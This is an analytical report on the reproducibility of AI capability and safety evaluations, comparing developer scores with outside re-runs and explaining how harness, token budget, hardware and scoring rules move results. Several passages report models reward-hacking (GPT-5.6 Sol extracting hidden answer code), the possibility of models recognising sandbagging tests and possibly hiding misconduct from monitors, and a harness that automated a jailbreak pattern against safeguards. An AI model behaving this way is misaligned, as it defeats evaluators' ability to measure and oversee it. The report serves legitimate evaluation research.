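Errington and colleagues found no consistent link between replication success and whether the original researchers shared materials or gave better explanations. They should have found one if most of the failures had come from not knowing the right technique. The sample was small enough that they could have missed a moderate effect, and they accept that they can't rule out mistakes of their own.

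The Brazilian organisers assigned each experiment to three laboratories. A committee that had not seen the results then rejected 53 of the 143 completed replications, mostly for departures from the plan or faulty design. Including the rejected ones barely changed the success rates. The replications also differed from the original results more than they differed from one another, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the original papers. But replicators also make errors, and the organisers later had to correct mistakes in how they had compiled the data for 26 replications.

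Ayoubi and colleagues had a simpler defence because they tested several antibodies for the same protein side by side. If one worked and another didn't, the cells and equipment were probably not the cause. They had also agreed the procedures with the manufacturers, who could review the reports before publication. Even so, an antibody that fails under a standard procedure might work under another. The testers give no overall scores for this reason, according to *YCharOS open antibody characterisation data*.

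In the microarray project, comparing three laboratories that used the same type of chip could reveal an unusual result from one of them. In the brain-scan project, any fault had to lie in the analysis, but the analysts were not necessarily unskilled. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* describes 71 teams that tested one social-science hypothesis on the same data. About a quarter of their estimates were significantly negative and 17 per cent significantly positive, and the teams' expertise did not explain the difference. Experience did matter in the near-infrared project, however.

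In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) used simulations to show that one original study and one replication of typical size often can't settle whether a finding has replicated. A single failed replication is therefore a reason to investigate, but seldom enough to decide whether the original finding holds up.

### Why the rates do not apply to AI tests

The findings in these projects were selected differently from AI developers' measurements, so the cancer project's 46 per cent success rate for positive and null effects together does not imply that 54 per cent of developers' measurements are wrong. Journals prefer striking positive results, and the cancer project then picked the most prominent papers. Developers' safety claims, by contrast, are usually negative.

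The projects offer little evidence about negative results. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that decides which ideas go on to clinical trials. They argue that the project exposed many unreliable recommendations to go ahead, but left open how reliable the rejections are. Of the effects with usable figures, the original papers had reported only 15 as absent. Twelve of these held up on most criteria, but when Errington and colleagues combined the old and new data, five of the 15 became statistically significant. They warn that a small experiment finding no sign of toxicity can give misplaced confidence that a treatment is safe. An AI developer could likewise be too confident that a model is safe because it scored low on a short test.

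The criteria for success differ too. SCORE, a project that repeated 274 findings from the social and behavioural sciences, used 13 criteria, and *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. Most of these criteria concern whether an effect exists or how large it is, whereas an AI evaluator usually needs to know whether a score is above a threshold. Researchers are also inconsistent about what they count. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* examined 49 papers on large projects and found a clear definition of reproducibility in only 23.

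Finally, living material varies in ways that software does not, since cells change as they grow and mice differ from one another. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* reports that, across several laboratories, 10 of 12 results matched the overall finding on statistical significance, but only seven also matched on the size of the effect. An AI developer can give an outsider an exact copy of the model, the tasks and the harness. Re-runs should therefore agree more often than biology experiments do, and there are fewer innocent explanations when they disagree by more than chance allows.

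### What does apply

Results selected for being large tend to shrink when others repeat them. In SCORE, the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, although some of that drop was predictable because the project repeated only positive findings. For the same reason, a record benchmark score that a developer picked from several attempts should fall when an evaluator repeats the test, and a score picked for being low should rise.

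Written methods are also seldom enough to reproduce a result, even when the work is entirely on a computer. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how independent teams recomputed the results of 64 recent psychology articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58 per cent when they started from the final dataset, but only 28 per cent when they started from the raw data, because they had to reconstruct how the original researchers had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude. To re-analyse an AI test, an evaluator would likewise need both the transcripts and the code that scored them.

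Analysis choices alone can change a result. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports that this happened even with simulated brain scans. AI tests involve similar choices. Suppose a model passes 46 of 100 tasks, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a tool was broken in ten of the tasks it failed. Counting those ten as failures gives 46 per cent, while excluding them gives 46 out of 90, or 51 per cent. Both choices are defensible, so the developer and the independent evaluator should agree on the rule before either sees the score.

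## Side-by-side comparisons: developers' AI scores and outside re-runs

Several outside groups have tested AI models whose developers had already published scores. The outside scores were close to the developers' own on a multiple-choice science test, but on a hard mathematics test one developer's scores were more than twice as high as the outside ones. US government testers have also rated two Chinese models well below their developers' claims.

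### Eight pairs of scores on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts can answer and most other people can't. Epoch AI tested one model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the developers' published scores.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error | p-value |
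|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
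| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

To test each pair, Epoch AI divided the difference between the two scores by its standard error. The result for GPT-5 is 0.55, and none of the eight results comes close to 1.96, the threshold for statistical significance. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, which means asking the model each question many times and submitting its most common answer.

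The data rule out large exaggerations by these developers on this test, but not small ones, because a published score had to be 4 to 6 points above Epoch AI's for the difference to be statistically significant. If a developer had added two points to its score, the comparison would have had only about a one in nine chance of detecting it.

Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's. If higher and lower scores were equally likely, six or more of the eight would be higher about one time in seven, so this is only weak evidence that developers' scores run high. One of the two exceptions is barely relevant, because Mistral hadn't reported a score for its model and Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. The seven scores that developers reported were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's on average. If the seven comparisons are independent, the 95 per cent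 confidence interval for that average runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points. The developers' scores may have been accurate, or favourable settings may typically have added a point or two.

Epoch AI's standard errors are also too large for this comparison. For a score of 72 per cent on 198 independent questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.2 points, which is Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek R1. But the developers used the same questions, so much of this error should cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Consistent with this, none of the eight differences is larger than one standard error, which would happen only about one time in 20 if the standard errors were right. A question-by-question comparison would require the developers to release their models' answers.

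Epoch AI describes the eight models as a curated subset and warns that other benchmarks may give different results. GPQA Diamond is easy to repeat, since the questions are public and the model only has to pick an answer. Developers also want high scores on it, because high scores sell models. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer that wants to release its model would rather see a low score. Honest reporting on GPQA Diamond is therefore little evidence about whether developers' scores understate dangerous abilities.

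### FrontierMath and OpenAI's o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics that Epoch AI had created. No earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and measured about 10 per cent. The gap was wider for a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32 per cent and Epoch AI measured 11.

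The gaps, about four standard errors for o3 and more than five for o3-mini, are too large to be due to chance. But *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explain that the two organisations ran different tests.

| | OpenAI's test of o3 | Epoch AI's test of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Prerelease version | Released version |
| Computing budget | "Aggressive" settings | Probably up to 100,000 tokens per problem |
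| Harness and tools | OpenAI's own, possibly more powerful | Epoch AI's own, with the ability to run Python code |
| Problems | Probably an early set of 180 | A later set of 290 |

If the later set included the earlier one, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's score would be about 45 problems out of 180. Even if the released model had solved the same 45 and none of the 110 new ones, it would have scored 15.5 per cent. The same calculation for o3-mini gives 20 per cent, well above Epoch AI's 11 per cent.

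A difference in model version may help explain the gap between o3's scores. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general. A version difference is less likely to explain the gap for o3-mini, because OpenAI published the 32 per cent score when it released the model.

The computing budget is the most likely main cause of the gap between o3's scores. A bigger allowance of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, lets it work on a problem for longer. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 scored above 25 per cent in "aggressive test-time compute settings". According to Gülen (2025), Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's own 10 per cent. If that lower figure came from the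 prerelease model at ordinary settings, the new version and the new problems explain very little of the gap.

The effect of the harness is harder to assess. Epoch AI let the model run Python code, so the discrepancy did not come from lacking that tool, but OpenAI's harness may have helped the model in other ways. Epoch AI's independent measurement did not identify the cause. To separate the possible causes, someone would have to run the released o3 with OpenAI's harness and budget, or the December version with Epoch AI's.

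Both scores may be correct. Epoch AI's score would be more useful to a customer, because it describes the model that people could buy. But the higher score would matter more in a test of dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker may also be willing to spend heavily on computing. If 20 per cent had been a safety threshold, anyone relying on Epoch AI's score would have missed that the model could cross it.

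### OpenAI's stake in the benchmark

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, but few people knew this until the day it announced o3's score. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying.

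OpenAI and Epoch AI verbally agreed that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was accurate but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen.

Later results give some reassurance. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a separate set of extremely hard FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once. These were five of the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen (25 per cent) and three of the other 28 (11 per cent). The opposite pattern would be more likely if OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it held. However, the numbers are small, and they concern a later model than o3.

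The arrangement would work poorly for a safety test, even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. A company that owns the questions can tune a model or harness to them without training on them directly. It also decides which other outsiders may check the questions and answers.

### What FrontierMath measures now

Newer models have since surpassed the o3 scores. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87 per cent on the main set of problems and 88 per cent on Tier 4. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, shows that GPT-6.1 Sol had reached 100 per cent on the private Tier 4 problems by late September. By then, Epoch AI had announced a benchmark of 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026.

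Those high scores come from a version of the benchmark corrected after an audit found errors in 42 per cent of the original problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of 350. Epoch AI had previously known of uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent of the problems, and had treated 10 per cent as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

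OpenAI and Epoch AI were both using faulty problems in 2025. Correcting the problems raised every model's score but left the ranking mostly unchanged. A company that only wants to know which model is best could tolerate such errors, but they are more serious for a company comparing a score with a safety threshold, because they make every model look weaker than it is.

An outside evaluator can also introduce new faults. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked such problems wrong under its scoring rules. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent. xAI had paid for the test, but Epoch AI kept the right to publish whatever it found.

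### US government tests of open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so outside evaluators can test exactly what the developer released without asking for access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared several open-weight models from Chinese companies with leading American models.

In May 2026 CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table shows CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

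| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (private) | Programming | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (partly private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
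| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% |

CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, to check that it had set the model up correctly. But DeepSeek's model trailed the leaders by much more on CAISI's wider set of benchmarks than on the ones DeepSeek chose to report.

The pattern has several possible explanations. Both models score above 90 per cent on the mathematics tests, so those tests can't separate them well. DeepSeek may have trained its model with well-known public benchmarks in mind, or the training data may have included some of the questions, but that can't be the full explanation because the hacking challenges are public too. CAISI's harness may also have suited some models better than others. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget.

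CAISI chose its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good safeguard against picking the ones that favour American models. But it has not released PortBench, so nobody else can check that score. CAISI is also independent of the developer but belongs to a government with an interest in the outcome. When it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted the US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, as saying the report was "clear that American AI dominates".

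CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model from another Chinese company. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. On PortBench, however, it scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8, and was also well behind the older Opus 4.6. CAISI again reproduced the developer's scores, in this case on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

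Z.ai had published nothing on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its safeguards or its resistance to attackers who try to take control of it, so there was no developer's score to replicate. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software. Outsiders limited to repeating developers' published results would have missed all of this.

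### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has checked a conclusion much closer to a release decision. OpenAI's safety policy has a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, or by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, was at this level, and it later rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

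An earlier outside test had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100 per cent on two groups of individual hacking tasks, but says the abilities Irregular saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

AISI then tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with a US security firm. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for the model to find. The model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take control of the Windows systems in the research department. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) counts 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2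 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

AISI says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Irregular may have underestimated GPT-6 Astra or meant something stricter by "fully hardened". Both are plausible, because Zero Energy was easier to attack than AISI had intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a router setup mistake that let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off some of Windows's built-in protections for technical reasons, and nobody was defending the network.

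If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty setup, its failures suggest that the router mistake alone was not enough to compromise the network. The Astra models still had to invent techniques and build their own tools. AISI's result is therefore strong evidence that they can devise and carry out a new attack when given only a goal, and weaker evidence that they can do so against a hardened target. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, another 12 runs with the router fixed would cost about $2,000, not counting staff time, which is little given the decisions that depend on the result.

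The mistake was also in the less dangerous direction, and OpenAI had already given the models its highest rating. Outside confirmation would have been more useful if OpenAI had rated them just below the threshold.

### Private tests of unreleased models

Epoch AI and CAISI mostly compared scores on public benchmarks, using models that the public could already buy or download. Developers' release decisions depend more on private tests of unreleased models, and more errors probably go undetected in those tests. Anyone with access to a released model can run the GPQA Diamond questions, so a company that exaggerates its score can expect someone to notice soon after release. Outsiders may never get the chance to find a mistake in a private test.

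OpenAI reports, for example, that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its own tests of attempts to get round the model's cybersecurity safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a model that can break into company networks, this may be the most important number in the decision to release it. Zero Energy doesn't check this figure, because AISI ran that test with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. AISI also didn't publish its result until December, although Epoch AI's *AI in math* shows that GPT-6 Astra was already at the top of Epoch AI's overall ranking in mid-September.

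To find out how often private tests are wrong, outside evaluators would need to re-run an unbiased sample of them on the exact model versions the developers tested, and repeat some with new tasks.

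## Experiments on test conditions: why two testers get different numbers from one model

OpenAI and Epoch AI got very different scores for o3, but their tests differed in so many ways that nobody could work out how much each difference mattered. Several groups have now changed one test condition at a time and measured the effect. Some changes move a score by less than a percentage point, while others, such as changing how attempts in which the model cheated are scored, can multiply the result more than twentyfold.

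### The harness

A long hacking task can produce more text than a model can take in at once. Some harnesses handle this with compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary so that the model can keep working. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness used compaction. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model every time they ran the test.

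The choice of harness can also change how models compare, because compaction helps only models that would otherwise run out of room in their context window. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page, which covers a benchmark of tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer, therefore gives a separate result for each pairing of a model with a ready-made harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

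The results of safeguard tests also depend on the harness. Testers at AISI found one attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern automatically and kept it in place through long exchanges. A tester who only typed one prompt at a time could have concluded the safeguards were much stronger.

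### Token budgets and repeated attempts

A larger token budget lets a model keep trying for longer. OpenAI cites an AISI cyber range test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the larger budget did not reach the limit of what the models could do.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effect of token budget on a wider range of tests in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks with more tokens than testers usually allow. They raised some budgets far more than others, so the last column of the table converts the average gains to a common scale.

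| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
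| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose little, but the budget also rose by only about a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, the models had more than 600 times the usual budget and gained almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems. Still, the benchmarks differ so much that an evaluator can't apply one standard correction for budget.

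Newer models generally make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. A developer that tests each new model with last year's budget may therefore underestimate how much more capable its models have become. A plateau can also mean either that a model is stuck or that it has already completed most of the task. When AISI tested five models with up to 100 million tokens on a cyber range called The Last Ones, three were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Sonnet 4.5, had stopped making progress, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

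McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9 points when the models got no feedback and 25 points when the harness told them whether each answer was correct. Such feedback is realistic in a hacking test, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but less realistic for a question whose answer the user can't check.

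These gains count an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Two testers using the same budget could therefore get different scores if one graded the best answer and the other graded the last.

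OpenAI suggests that evaluators also report the expected cost of each success. If a model breaks into a network in one run out of 20, and each run costs $100, a success costs about $2,000. Many criminals could afford that, so a 5 per cent success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

### Memory, processing power and chance

Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match those on the public leaderboard. Up to 6 per cent of tasks failed because of faults in its computer cluster. Each task ran in a separate workspace with a fixed amount of memory, and Anthropic's system shut down any workspace that exceeded its limit, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

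Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on the same tasks, with the same harness, at six levels of computing resources. Allowing three times the specified resources cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent. The score barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the score by almost 4 more points, because the model could install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory. The total gain over the strictest setting was 6 points, enough to take a model scoring 46 per cent past a threshold of 50.

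Both settings are valid. A strict limit favours models that write efficient code, while a loose one favours models that solve problems with heavy computation. For tests of dangerous abilities, the loose limit is usually better because an attacker can rent a bigger machine. The effect also varies by benchmark. SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and on 227 of them, providing five times the memory raised scores by only 1.5 points.

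Anthropic recommends that benchmark designers specify both the resources each task is guaranteed and the higher limit at which the system stops the task. It advises setting the two so that scores at either level differ by no more than chance would explain. Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed this method for version 4.0 and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0, although they also repaired some tasks and removed others.

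Anthropic's staff have noticed that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though they have not measured this. An outside evaluator who reaches the model over the internet can't easily reserve hardware for tests, as a developer can.

Scores vary even when testers change nothing. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench Verified tasks by three models. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, one reason is that providers process requests from many users in batches, which can slightly alter the output.

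Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. That threshold is too low if each score comes from one run, since chance alone can produce a bigger gap.

### Cheating and other scoring decisions

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the model has an estimated 50 per cent chance of success. To calculate it, METR records how long human experts take to complete each task and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

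GPT-5.4's horizon at first appeared to be about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the task or grader instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The choice of rule mattered far more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested before its June release. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

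| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

All three rules have drawbacks. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can make it look weaker than it is. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The choice of rule can change a model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

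METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured itself and shared.

Deciding what counts as cheating also takes judgement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes running each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before settling the scores. Another careful team could reach different verdicts on the same transcripts.

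Testers who agree on every success and failure may still calculate different horizons. Re-analysing METR's published data and code, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) noted in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR bases a task's length only on the people who completed it. Accounting for the people who tried and failed raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the time it takes for horizons to double, which shows how fast models are improving, changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more robust than the horizon of any one model, although a release decision would use the horizon of one model.

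Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

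METR also fixed a mistake in its own statistical fitting in March 2026. It warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### When a re-run repeats a misleading number

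Two testers who use the same harness, budget, hardware and scoring should get similar scores. Their result is then reproducible, but it may still not be valid.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version Anthropic used for its memory experiment, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In a corrected version, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents, while the ranking stayed almost the same. Even careful re-runs on the old version would have produced consistent results that understated what the agents could do.

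A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested can have the same effect, and this is harder to fix. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Its testers led the model to believe that high scores might cause the developer to remove the ability or block the model's release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100 per cent on two question-and-answer versions of the test and 99.6 per cent on another task, according to OpenAI.

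The Apollo team also read the model's reasoning. They found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52 per cent of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The scores can't show whether GPT-5.5 answered correctly because it has no tendency to underperform or because it recognised a test for underperformance and behaved accordingly.

A re-run can't separate them either, because it presents the same scenario with the same clues. The model would probably recognise the test as often as before and give the same correct answers. A second laboratory would have the same problem as the one that confirmed Volkswagen's emissions figures. Agreement between the two sets of results would show only that GPT-5.5 answers correctly in this scenario.

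Evaluators could improve an independent measurement by varying the clues that the model is being tested. They might write several versions of the scenario, some more like ordinary work, and check whether the model performs worse in the versions where it shows less suspicion. To judge its suspicion, they would need to see its reasoning, which OpenAI has made available to METR and Apollo for its evaluations since GPT-5. Even with that access, the International Network describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

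A model's reasoning is useful evidence only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make it look innocent. GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct somewhat reassured METR, partly because OpenAI doesn't train on the reasoning. METR argued that since this misconduct was visible, worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. METR also said it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its behaviour from monitors. Telling whether a model behaves well or hides its misconduct requires access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

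### What a developer must hand over for a re-run

OpenAI's playbook lists the details that outside evaluators should report about their tests. An outsider who wants to re-run one of OpenAI's tests needs the same details from OpenAI. The table combines this list with advice from the International Network, Anthropic and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose recommendations appear in ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

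| Item | Details to hand over |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, who runs it and how, any compression, reasoning setting, safeguards on or off |
| Tasks | The exact version of every task, with its files |
| Prompts | Full wording, plus the versions the developer tried and discarded |
| Harness | Code version, tools, retries, method of compaction |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, attempts and time, and the cost |
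| Computing resources | Guaranteed memory and processing power, and the level at which the system stops a task |
| Scoring | Grader code, or the version and instructions of an AI grader, and the rule for combining several attempts |
| Exclusions | Every run removed or rescored because of cheating, refusals or faults, with the reason |

The row on computing resources comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's list covers time and cost but not memory or processor limits, so two testers could both follow it and still get scores several points apart on a coding test.

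Developers may treat the row on exclusions as a detail more often than any other, yet it covers the choice that moved GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate from 11 hours to more than 270. Refusals need the same care, because a model that refuses a hacking task scores zero on it, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell whether the model refused the task or couldn't do it.

The International Network's guidance, which it completed in July 2026, builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated testing, and adopts three design principles from NIST: tests should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and keep costs under control. The guidance mainly covers tests in which a model answers questions. For agents, which use tools over many steps, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents. This gap is significant because budget, hardware and cheating matter most for agents. UK AISI's *International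 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of guidance.

Developers can't publish everything in the table. The Canadian institute advises withholding questions about weapons, methods for getting round safeguards, and enough of the test questions to keep them out of future models' training data. It suggests that evaluators give the public a general description and share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as government institutes. This is sensible, but it means only evaluators whom the developer or a government trusts can faithfully re-run the most important safety tests, and everyone else will have to judge the results from a description.

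### A fixed harness or the strongest one

An evaluator can use the same harness for every model or tune it to each one. Using the same harness makes scores comparable, because differences between models can't come from the tools, while tuning it shows more of what a particular model can do. The International Network advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but to decide how much to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn.

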